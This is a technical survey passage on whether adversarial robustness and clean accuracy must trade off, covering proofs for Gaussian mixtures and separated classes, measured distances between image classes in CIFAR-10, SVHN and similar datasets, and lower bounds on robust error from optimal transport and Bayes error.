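*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a loss of clean accuracy in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The paper studies in-context learning, where a network reads labelled examples of a new task and then classifies a new input without changing its weights. Each task has two equally common Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same noise, and tasks differ by a random rotation. The adversary can change the new input, but not the examples, by an ℓ2 distance smaller than the distance from the origin to either class mean.

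Kumano used a simplified transformer with linear attention and enough layers for the task. With unlimited training tasks and examples per task, adversarial training gives it the best possible robust accuracy. But its clean accuracy stays below the best possible by a fixed amount whenever the noise differs between directions that help separate the classes. If the noise is the same in all of those directions, its clean accuracy is also the best possible.

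In this limit, the transformer classifies by the sign of a weighted sum. If the i-th feature has mean μᵢ for the positive class and variance λᵢ, the best weights are proportional to

μᵢ / λᵢ for clean accuracy, and μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ) for robust accuracy,

where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the radius. The clean rule puts a large weight on any feature with little noise, even if its mean is so small that the adversary can easily reverse it. Adding τ reduces that weight. With equal variances, τ divides all the weights by the same factor, which changes no decision.

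For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The clean rule gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. It has 98.7% clean accuracy but 0.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.54. The best robust rule at that radius has τ = 1 and gives the second feature about 0.4 times the weight of the first. It has 86.0% clean accuracy and 69.2% robust accuracy.

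This loss comes from the overlap between the classes and the unequal noise, not from the restriction to linear attention. On these Gaussian tasks, the best rule of any kind is a weighted sum, whether the goal is clean or robust accuracy.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The theorem does not show that these drops in clean accuracy were necessary, because photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

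### The reply that real classes are separated

Yang and colleagues reply that Tsipras and colleagues' distribution is not r-separated. The weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value under either label, and x₁ is sometimes wrong, so almost any input could occur with either label. The bound also requires a radius of at least 2η, the distance between a weak feature's two means. If two classes are at least 2r apart, an adversary with a radius of r can move an input at most halfway to the other class. The usual radii are less than half the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes.

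The same reply applies to the other classification proofs described so far. The Gaussian classes overlap, and the intervals in Zhang and colleagues' example touch. None of these proofs establishes a tradeoff for data with a gap between classes wider than twice the radius.

But gaps between the images in a dataset do not show that the underlying distribution is separated. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels differ by random noise in every feature, and the largest of these 10,000 differences is almost certain to exceed 2. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the classes would therefore be more than 2 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over 30 times the adversary's radius of 0.06. The sample would look well separated, but the theorem would still apply to new inputs from the same distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular images, although their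 theorem is about whole distributions.

### Tradeoffs among simple classifiers

A tradeoff can also appear because the available classifiers are too simple. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumed that robust image classifiers exist, because people appear to recognise images robustly. Tsipras and colleagues dispute that assumption, arguing that nobody has shown people to be both highly accurate and robust on standard datasets, and that networks may outperform people on some tasks by using features people ignore.

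Nakkiran's first construction resembles the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, but each feature is exactly −1 or +1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.5 can move every feature towards the wrong label and reverse the sum. Random noise of the same size does little harm, because it mostly cancels out. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier keeps its robust error close to zero on this data, however many features it has. For linear classifiers that either ignore a feature or give it a weight of 1, he proved that

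robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ that does not depend on the number of features. As clean error approaches zero, robust error must approach 100%.

A classifier slightly more complex than a linear one avoids the tradeoff. It rounds each feature to −1 or +1 and then adds up the results. The rounding undoes the adversary's changes, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Someone who tested only linear classifiers would find a consistent tradeoff and might wrongly attribute it to the data.

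Rounding works only because the features have two possible values, so Nakkiran added a construction without such an easy remedy. In its simplest form, the input is a string of bits followed by one extra number that reveals the label but is small enough for the adversary to erase. The label is also a function of the bits, but computing that function takes time exponential in the length of the string. An ordinary classifier can read the extra number and make no errors, but a robust one has to compute the function. Such a classifier exists, but it would be far too slow to use on long strings. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that one too hard for networks of a given size to compute would be more realistic.

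These examples show that a tradeoff in current networks could come from the networks' limits, but not that it does, since Nakkiran proved nothing about image data or the networks people train on it.

### How far the best robust boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allowed any decision boundary between two classes and asked how far the boundary with the lowest robust error can lie from the Bayes boundary. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, not only linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more flexible classifier would not remove that tradeoff.

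Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, calculated within a bounded part of the input space. It compares the regions that two classifiers assign to the same class, and equals the greatest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other. For the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, they proved that this distance is at most

- a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and
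- a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth in a sense suited to the chosen norm.

The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the Bayes boundary. It therefore applies to classes that meet or overlap, not to the separated classes that Yang and colleagues study. It is compatible with the earlier impossibility proofs because it describes what happens on fixed data as the radius shrinks. For example, the bound on robust accuracy for the data of Tsipras and colleagues no longer applies once ε falls below 2η.

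An earlier result by Morris and Murray gave a distance of order ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual radius, that factor is about 0.999, so the bound is almost uninformative. In the newer bounds, the powers of ε do not depend on d, but the constants do. For smooth boundaries, Morris and colleagues give a constant proportional to d. At a radius of 8/255 and d = 3,072, dε is about 96, while two images can differ by at most 1 in ℓ∞ distance, so the bound is not useful for CIFAR-10 unless the remaining factors are very small. Their version for finite training sets also needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

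The loss of test accuracy depends on how many inputs lie between the boundaries and how strongly they favour one class, so the distance between the boundaries does not determine it. In the earlier example with 80% negative inputs, a radius of 0.05 moves the best threshold by 0.036 but lowers clean accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because inputs near the Bayes threshold are almost equally likely to belong to either class. A radius of 0.5 moves the threshold by 0.69 and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A small distance between the boundaries also does not guarantee high robust accuracy, because even the best boundary may have many inputs within the adversary's reach.

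## Measured distances between image classes

The proofs that accuracy and robustness must trade off assume that classes touch or overlap, so Yang and colleagues measured how far apart image classes are. For each training image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label, measured by ℓ∞ distance. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the search covers about 1.1 billion pairs. They also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

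The smallest of these distances has to be more than 2ε. Otherwise, the image halfway between the closest pair lies in both perturbation balls, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of the two images. The table compares the measured minimums with 2ε. The SVHN dataset contains photographs of house-number digits.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, train to train | Smallest distance, test to train | Train-to-train distance ÷ 2ε |
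|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets pass, though SVHN passes by a fairly small factor. Restricted ImageNet has the largest factor, mainly because its radius is small, only slightly more than one of the 255 brightness levels. At 4/255, the radius used in the ImageNet benchmarks, its factor would be 5.7.

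In two of the datasets, the classes are separated only after some cleaning. In SVHN, one image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a one and once as a five. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training images. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images were very noisy. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance between classes would be zero in both datasets.

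Yang and colleagues trained their Restricted ImageNet networks on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, but they do not give the image size for the distance measurements. Even if they measured the small versions, the same images at full size would be at least as far apart, because shrinking images by averaging neighbouring pixels cannot increase the largest pixel difference between them.

However, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is a weak condition. It means that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by 54 levels, while the other 3,071 could be identical. Almost any two photographs differ that much somewhere, whatever they show, so this distance is poor evidence that the classes are far apart. It is still enough for Yang and colleagues' theorem about separated classes, because an adversary who alters both images can reduce that difference by only 16 levels in total.

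### The same measurement with random labels

Yang and colleagues ran a control that tests this directly. They assigned labels to the images at random and measured the distances again.

| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest, train to train, random labels | Smallest, test to train, random labels | Mean, train to train, random labels | Mean, train to train, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.290 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
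| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.476 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.102 | 0.259 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.485 | 0.492 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 still pass both tests. SVHN passes only the test-to-train comparison. Restricted ImageNet fails both. Yang and colleagues point out that it contains some duplicated images, and random labelling can put copies of the same image into different classes.

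They take the control as support for their claim, since the smallest distances are larger with the original labels than with random ones. This shows that the closest pairs tend to belong to the same class. For a typical image, though, the nearest neighbour is hardly any closer when images of the same true class can also count. The mean distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.479 with the original labels and 0.476 with random ones, a difference of less than one brightness level.

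The larger problem is that randomly labelled CIFAR-10 is r-separated at the usual radius. A classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on the training images therefore exists, and it could work by storing them. But the classes overlap completely, because each is a random sample of the same images, so no classifier's expected accuracy on new randomly labelled images can exceed 10%. The r-separation of a dataset is therefore not good evidence that the underlying classes are separate, or that anyone could learn a robust classifier from the sample.

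### Why samples from overlapping classes look separated

A sample can look separated even when its classes overlap, and this takes far fewer than the 10,000 weak features in the earlier example. Suppose each input has d independent features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the labels are random. Two inputs are within 0.062 of each other on any given feature about 12% of the time. To be within 0.062 in ℓ∞ distance, they must be that close on every feature, which has a probability of about 0.12^d.

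For as many inputs as CIFAR-10 has training images, the expected number of conflicting pairs is about 0.7 with ten features and less than one billionth with twenty. Pixel values in photographs are far from independent, so an image's 3,072 values do not behave like 3,072 separate features, but photographs probably vary in many more than twenty ways.

Yang and colleagues accept that their samples cannot settle whether the full class distributions come close together. They argue that even if the distributions do, images that lie close to another class are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those sets. They add that if the samples represent the full range of each class, there is also a classifier that is accurate and robust on the whole distribution.

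The test-to-train distances show that no test image is so close to a training image of another class that being robust on one forces an error on the other. But randomly labelled CIFAR-10 also meets this condition, with a smallest distance of 0.098, so meeting it is no reason to expect a classifier learned from the training images to be right on the test images.

### The objection from curated data

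A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that no real-world data has well-separated classes, because lighting and lenses vary and other objects usually hide part of the subject of a photograph. The reviewer raised the paper's score after Yang and colleagues replied, but wrote that the reply had settled only some of these concerns.

Yang and colleagues partly agree. They write that standard datasets are quite clean, with few dogs that look like cats, and that relying on curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

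Poor lighting could remove the separation between classes. Halving the contrast of every SVHN image would halve every distance, and the smallest would fall from 0.094 to 0.047, below the required 0.062. But poor lighting does not explain why robust networks lose accuracy on benchmarks, because researchers measured that loss on the same curated images used to measure the distances. It does limit how far a result about CIFAR-10 applies to images from a street camera.

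### Lower bounds from matching images

A single conflicting pair is enough to break r-separation, even if it costs a classifier only one error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated how much error the conflicts force on every possible classifier. For two equally common classes, their method works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
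2. Give a pair a cost of 0 if the two images are at most 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise.
3. Pair off all the images, using each once, so that the average cost C is as small as possible.

The lowest robust error that any classifier can have on these images is then

(1 − C) / 2.

Suppose each class has 2,000 images and the best pairing contains 400 conflicting pairs. Then C is 0.8. A classifier must get at least one image wrong in each conflicting pair, so it makes at least 400 errors among the 4,000 images, an error rate of 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this bound exactly. C takes its name from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

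The same reasoning shows that the images Yang and colleagues removed hardly matter. Removing three SVHN images eliminated every conflict in the training set, so the conflicts force at most three errors, or 0.004% of the training images.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The classes were so well separated in ℓ∞ distance that Bhagoji and colleagues moved those results to an appendix. Yang and colleagues cite the zero bound at typical radii as further evidence against an inherent tradeoff, but it is not independent evidence, because the bound is automatically zero when no two images of different classes are within 2ε and there are therefore no conflicting pairs.

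Under the ℓ2 norm, adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and only 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an adversary needs a much larger radius on the two CIFAR-10 classes than on the other two pairs to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. The CIFAR-10 classes are the furthest apart by this measure, so something other than distance must make CIFAR-10 hard.

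Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more than two classes. This requires checking larger groups of balls as well as pairs, because three or more balls can share a point. Suppose three equally likely images belong to three different classes. If each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible labels in each overlap is right half the time. If all three balls share a point, a classifier can be right at most a third of the time. Dai and colleagues list every group of balls that share a point, require the chances of a correct answer within each group to add up to at most 1, and find the highest average accuracy that meets all these limits.

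Dai and colleagues compared this optimum with trained networks on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), using 1,000 images of each. Under ℓ2 attack, the error of a network trained with TRADES did not fall much below 60% at a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Larger networks reduced the error slightly at small radii but not at large ones. They suggest that either the network cannot represent a good enough classifier or training fails to find one.

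The exact calculation was too slow with all ten classes, so the researchers computed upper and lower bounds on the optimum. These bounds nearly met at the radii used in practice. Including groups of three or more images barely changed the result. At a radius of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the lower bound.

They also looked up the best certified models, which had 60% error on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 80% at a radius of 2, while the optimal error was zero at both. This comparison probably overstates the room for improvement, because the optimum is for training images, which a classifier could store, while leaderboards normally score models on test images.

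*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) also concerns bounds that hold for every classifier, but for losses other than the error rate.

### Ceilings from Bayes error

By contrast, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculated in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10, even at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. The best certified result had risen only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and they proposed that it was approaching a limit set by the data.

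They start from the premise that some images have no certain label. For example, a photograph that seems to show a cat may show the back of a dog, without enough detail to tell which. In reply to the claim that real datasets are well separated, they cite CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of CIFAR-10 images by human annotators, in which more than a third of the images did not get a single fixed label.

To turn this uncertainty into a ceiling, they first estimate each class's density across the input space with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every image and adds up the bumps. They then average each class's density over the perturbation ball, which spreads the class out, and prove that this can never lower the Bayes error. Finally, they count as an error every input that a perturbation could move across the boundary between the spread-out classes, and add the errors that remain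 elsewhere.

On Moons, a synthetic dataset with two features and a known density, spreading raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The calculated ceiling was 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. So the calculation gives a plausible figure when the density is known.

Zhang and Sun also tried a much stricter definition of robustness than the usual one, under which the classifier must match the true label of every other example inside the ball. As they drew more test examples from Moons, accuracy under this definition fell from 84.24% to less than one in ten million, because more of the balls contained examples of the other class. A small sample can hide this kind of overlap between classes, although the drop in accuracy also depends on the stricter definition.

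*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the same idea to a weaker form of robustness that tolerates errors on a small share of perturbations. Bayes error still sets a limit, but that limit corresponds to full robustness over a much smaller ball.

### Why the two kinds of limit disagree

The matching methods give a lowest possible error of zero on CIFAR-10, while Zhang and Sun find about 32%, mainly because the methods make different assumptions about the space between the sampled images. Matching treats the sampled images as the only ones that exist, each with one certain label. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which spreads probability around each sampled image, on the assumption that similar images exist there too. If the spread is wide enough, the estimated classes overlap even where the sampled images are far apart. With 5,000 training images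 per class and 3,072 values per image, the sample alone can hardly show how wide the spread should be.

The ceiling formula also seems to count the perturbation twice. Suppose one class consists only of the number 0, the other only of 2.2, and the radius is 1. A threshold at 1.1 classifies both correctly under every allowed change, so robust accuracy can be 100%. Zhang and Sun's formula first spreads the classes over the ranges −1 to 1 and 1.2 to 3.2. It then assumes the adversary can move these inputs by up to 1 again, which is enough to move 40% of each class into the other's range and gives a ceiling of 60%. If the data were only the sampled images, the double counting would affect the ceiling only where images from different classes were less than 3ε apart, or 0.024 at Zhang and Sun's CIFAR-10 radius. The closest such pair that Yang and colleagues found was 0.212 apart, so the low CIFAR-10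 ceiling must depend on the estimated density.

Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at between 3.1% and 5.2%, which would limit clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 96.9%. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%, which is a further reason to doubt that limit. Annotators may disagree about an image whose benchmark label a network can still predict, so their disagreement does not limit accuracy on the benchmark.

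The leading robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. If robust accuracy at 2/255 could not exceed 67.49%, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples within 2/255 of about 8% of the test images, despite searching a ball four times as wide. AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples, but it is unlikely to miss that many so close to the original images.

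## The proof that separated classes allow full accuracy and robustness

If classes lie far enough apart, a classifier can label every input correctly and keep each label fixed under attack. Yang and colleagues proved this in a few lines by writing down a function that does both. The proof works for any number of classes and any standard measure of distance.

A data distribution is r-separated if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart. This must hold for every input the classes can produce (their supports), not only for those in a dataset. Distances within a class can be any size, so two photographs of cats may be further apart than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and a class may consist of many scattered pieces. The classes may also differ in frequency, which forced a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness when they were overlapping Gaussians but does not when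 they are separated.

The theorem says that for any r-separated distribution there is a function f, with one score per class, such that

- within distance r of any data point, no score changes by more than 1/r times the distance moved, and
- the classifier that picks the class with the lowest score has 100% robust accuracy at radius r.

Clean accuracy must then be 100% too, because robust accuracy cannot exceed it.

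### The proof in three steps

The score for class i is the distance to that class, divided by r:

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r

A low score means that x is close to the class, so the classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. Networks usually predict the class with the highest score, but reversing the sign of every score would convert one form into the other.

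1. Suppose an adversary moves an input from x to x′, a distance d away. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the distance to class i can grow or shrink by at most d. Each score therefore changes by at most d/r, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.
2. A data point x of class y is at distance 0 from its own class, so its own score is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2.
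3. After the move, the score for class y is at most d/r and every other score is at least 2 − d/r. The score for class y is still the lowest as long as d is less than r.

This applies the earlier rule that a prediction is safe for any change smaller than m/(2L). Here the margin m is at least 2 and L is 1/r, so the prediction is safe for any change smaller than r.

For example, suppose one class covers the numbers from 0 to 0.3 and the other covers 0.7 to 1. The gap is 0.4, so r = 0.2. The point 0.3 has scores of 0 and 0.4/0.2 = 2. If an adversary moves it to 0.45, it is 0.15 from its own class and 0.25 from the other, so the scores become 0.75 and 1.25 and the label stays the same.

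The theorem also applies to much more intricate classes. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, intervals of alternating classes touch, and the Bayes classifier has no robust accuracy. If neighbouring intervals were more than 2ε apart, the theorem would guarantee a classifier with 100% clean and robust accuracy at radius ε, however many intervals there were.

### At radius r and beyond

At a distance of exactly r, the proof shows only that no other score is lower than the correct one, so another score can tie with it. In the example, moving 0.3 to 0.5 makes both scores 1. An adversary can also move 0.7 to 0.5, so whichever label a tie-breaking rule gives 0.5 is wrong for one of the two starting points. Strictly, the theorem needs either a gap of more than 2r between classes or changes smaller than r.

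*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves a converse with the same midpoint argument. If a classifier keeps its label throughout the ball of radius ε around every point in a set, then any two points it labels differently are more than 2ε apart. For a finite set of images, full accuracy and robustness are therefore possible exactly when all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

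The tie does not matter at the radii researchers normally use. UCSD ML's blog post about the result, *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, puts the limit for the CIFAR-10 training images at 0.105, far above these radii.

The theorem gives no guarantee for radii larger than r, where a tradeoff can return. Suppose both classes in the example are equally common, inputs are spread evenly over each interval, and the radius is 0.5. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly can have at most 33% robust accuracy. A threshold at 0.8 raises robust accuracy to 50%, the highest possible, but mislabels a third of the upper class, which lowers clean accuracy to 83%.

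### Why nobody can build this classifier from a sample

Computing an image's cat score requires knowing its distance to the nearest of all possible cat images, including those nobody has taken. Anyone who knew all these distances could already classify perfectly, because every image is at distance zero from its own class. The construction therefore assumes a solution to the problem that training is meant to solve.

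Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, describe the same obstacle for a related function, the signed distance to the Bayes classifier's decision boundary. Among all classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, this function guarantees the largest safe ℓ2 radii. But nobody can construct it explicitly, because the Bayes classifier is unknown.

With a finite training set, the distance to each class can be replaced by the distance to its nearest training image. The class with the lowest score is then the class of the nearest training image overall, so this is the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. Yang and colleagues note that it agrees with their classifier only with unlimited data or known class supports.

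Suppose the training points in the one-dimensional example are 0.05 and 0.1 from the lower class and 0.7 and 0.9 from the upper one. The nearest-neighbour boundary is halfway between 0.1 and 0.7, at 0.4 instead of 0.5. An adversary can then change the predicted label by moving an input from 0.3 to 0.45, although 0.15 is less than r.

A few more samples would fix this example, but photographs are much harder. The random-label measurements suggest that CIFAR-10 images are hardly closer in ℓ∞ distance to images of their own class than to other images, so the nearest training image is probably a poor predictor of a new photograph's class.

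The theorem also gives no training procedure and no estimate of how many examples a learner would need. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) proved in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that, even when classes are separated, learning a robust linear classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

### Networks trained with access to the test set

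The theorem concerns functions in general, so it leaves open whether a neural network of ordinary size could represent a suitable one for photographs. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures with access to the test set, which they acknowledge is an unfair advantage. They used the loss from robust self-training (RST), which in their version adds the ordinary loss on each clean image to twice the loss on the worst perturbed version found.

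| Dataset | Network | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | WideResNet-40-10 | 0.031 | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40-10 | 0.031 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

These results show that a standard architecture can fit the labels of these particular images and withstand the attack on nearly all of them. The last column gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy, as attack results usually do. Still, the results are good evidence that the low robust accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks does not come from a lack of capacity.

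The networks' results are no evidence of accuracy or robustness on new images, because their training used the test images. Yang and colleagues got 83.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.75% against ten steps of PGD when they used the same architecture and loss without the test images, though with a different optimiser.

A network can classify its training images accurately and robustly even when the labels carry no information about the images. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES at a radius of 8/255. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and under a ten-step PGD attack.

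With the same random labels, ordinary adversarial training failed to converge, and changing the architecture, the optimiser, the perturbation radius or the number of attack steps did not help. Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. TRADES includes a loss on the clean images, so the network could memorise those first and become robust afterwards. When they started adversarial training with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss, it converged too. So even on the training images, a training method can fail to find a robust network when one exists.

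### The reviewers' objections

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that the classifier in the proof has to compare each new input with every training example. Using the classifier would require access to all the training data, which the reviewer considered infeasible or contrary to policy.

The objection describes the nearest-neighbour version. The main weakness of that version is that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images do not show the full extent of its ten classes. Computation is less of a problem, because comparing an image with all 50,000 involves about 154 million colour values, which an ordinary computer can process quickly.

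In their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, Yang and colleagues agreed that the classifier has limitations. They said they used it to prove that the tradeoff is not intrinsic for r-separated data and did not intend it for practical use.

Another reviewer regretted that the paper offered no method for achieving both accuracy and robustness, and doubted that its main claim was new, since earlier papers had shown that adversarial examples can improve accuracy when the perturbations are small. Yang and colleagues answered that those papers report only small gains, while they claim that accuracy and robustness should both be nearly perfect on standard datasets. They said they had given evidence that a suitable method should exist, but did not claim to have designed one.

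That answer fairly defends the theorem, but Yang and colleagues go further in their reply, writing that the problem must lie with the algorithms because robust networks lose accuracy even on r-separated datasets. This does not follow, because too little training data could cause the same loss even with the best possible algorithm.

Yang and colleagues suggest adversarial pruning for datasets whose classes overlap more. This earlier method removes training examples until the remaining ones are r-separated. They acknowledge that it lowers accuracy somewhat, so the tradeoff remains for overlapping classes.

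The meta-reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues judged its contributions novel and solid, but noted that some reviewers had criticised its measure of smoothness.

### What the proof requires of local Lipschitzness

The margin rule used in the third step holds for any classifier, regardless of how its scores were obtained. Local Lipschitzness therefore guarantees robustness when the margin is large enough.

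A small Lipschitz constant guarantees nothing without that margin, because rescaling the scores can make the constant arbitrarily small. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, which shows how little the constant alone restricts a network.

This also helps explain results that the reviewer who asked for a method found inconsistent with the paper's argument. On MNIST, a small network trained with TRADES at β = 6 had a lower empirical Lipschitz constant than one trained adversarially (2.87 against 8.84), but also lower accuracy under attack (93.7% against 97.2%). The theory does not predict that the network with the lower constant will be more robust unless its margins are also large enough. The TRADES network also had a lower ceiling on its accuracy under attack, because its clean accuracy was only 97.5%.

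The proof also shows that a small Lipschitz constant is compatible with perfect accuracy on separated classes. The scores in the proof have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r everywhere, not just near the data, because the triangle inequality holds for any two inputs.

The UCSD ML post nevertheless cites earlier work as showing that enforcing a global Lipschitz constant is too strict. Leino and colleagues disagree. They proved that if a classifier's local constants are small enough to guarantee its labels on a finite set of points, another classifier gives those points the same labels and has a global constant small enough to guarantee them. They built this second classifier from the 1-nearest-neighbour boundary, with scores that grow in proportion to the distance from it. But they warn that such networks may be hard to find by training.

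A network can be accurate or robust without having a small local Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% clean accuracy and an empirical constant of about 426. A robust network could also have a large constant. Suppose the correct class's score swings rapidly between 5 and 15 as the input moves through the perturbation ball, while every other score stays at 0. The predicted label never changes, but faster swings make the constant larger.

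If a classifier is accurate and robust on every image in a finite set, images of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. The construction of Yang and colleagues then gives another classifier that assigns the same labels to those images and has a small Lipschitz constant and a large enough margin to be robust. Requiring local Lipschitzness therefore never rules out full accuracy and robustness on a finite set of images where both are possible, although it may make a good network harder to find by training.

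## Proofs that a robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

When classes are separated, an accurate and robust classifier must exist, but finding it could take more training examples than anyone has, a larger network than anyone can build, or more computation than anyone can perform. For each obstacle, researchers have constructed data on which it provably occurs.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

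*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with d features. The class means are θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown vector whose entries have a typical size of 1. Each feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ.

A learner can get high clean accuracy here from a single labelled example. It multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the clean error is then at most 1% if σ is below a constant times d^(1/4).

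Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. Each weight learned from one example is the correct value plus noise five times as large, so about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. On a clean input, these errors mostly cancel out over the 10,000 features, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.25 moves every feature against the sign of its weight, so the effects add up. The adversary gains more when the weights are noisier, and here robust accuracy is about 47%. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and raises robust accuracy to almost 100%.

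Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging on the order of ε²√d examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy, for any radius ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough. They proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an average robust error of almost 50%, even with unlimited computing power.

The proof of the lower bound considers how new inputs are distributed given the training examples. Positive inputs are distributed symmetrically around an estimated mean z, and negative inputs have the same spread around −z. With few examples, the learner has little evidence about any single entry of θ, so every entry of z is smaller than ε in magnitude. The adversary can then subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. This gives both classes the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

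The classes have negligible overlap in this model, and a classifier given the true θ would have nearly perfect clean and robust accuracy in the example above. The extra data requirement is moderate because it grows with √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues gave every feature the value −1 or +1, as in Nakkiran's first construction. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each feature needs only one example. They tested this idea by building a fixed thresholding layer into image networks. The layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

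Their image experiments fit the Gaussian model better. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified all its training images correctly under attack, but on test images its accuracy fell from about 87% on clean images to 47% under attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images including its extra set, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

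### A robust rule that the examples barely reveal

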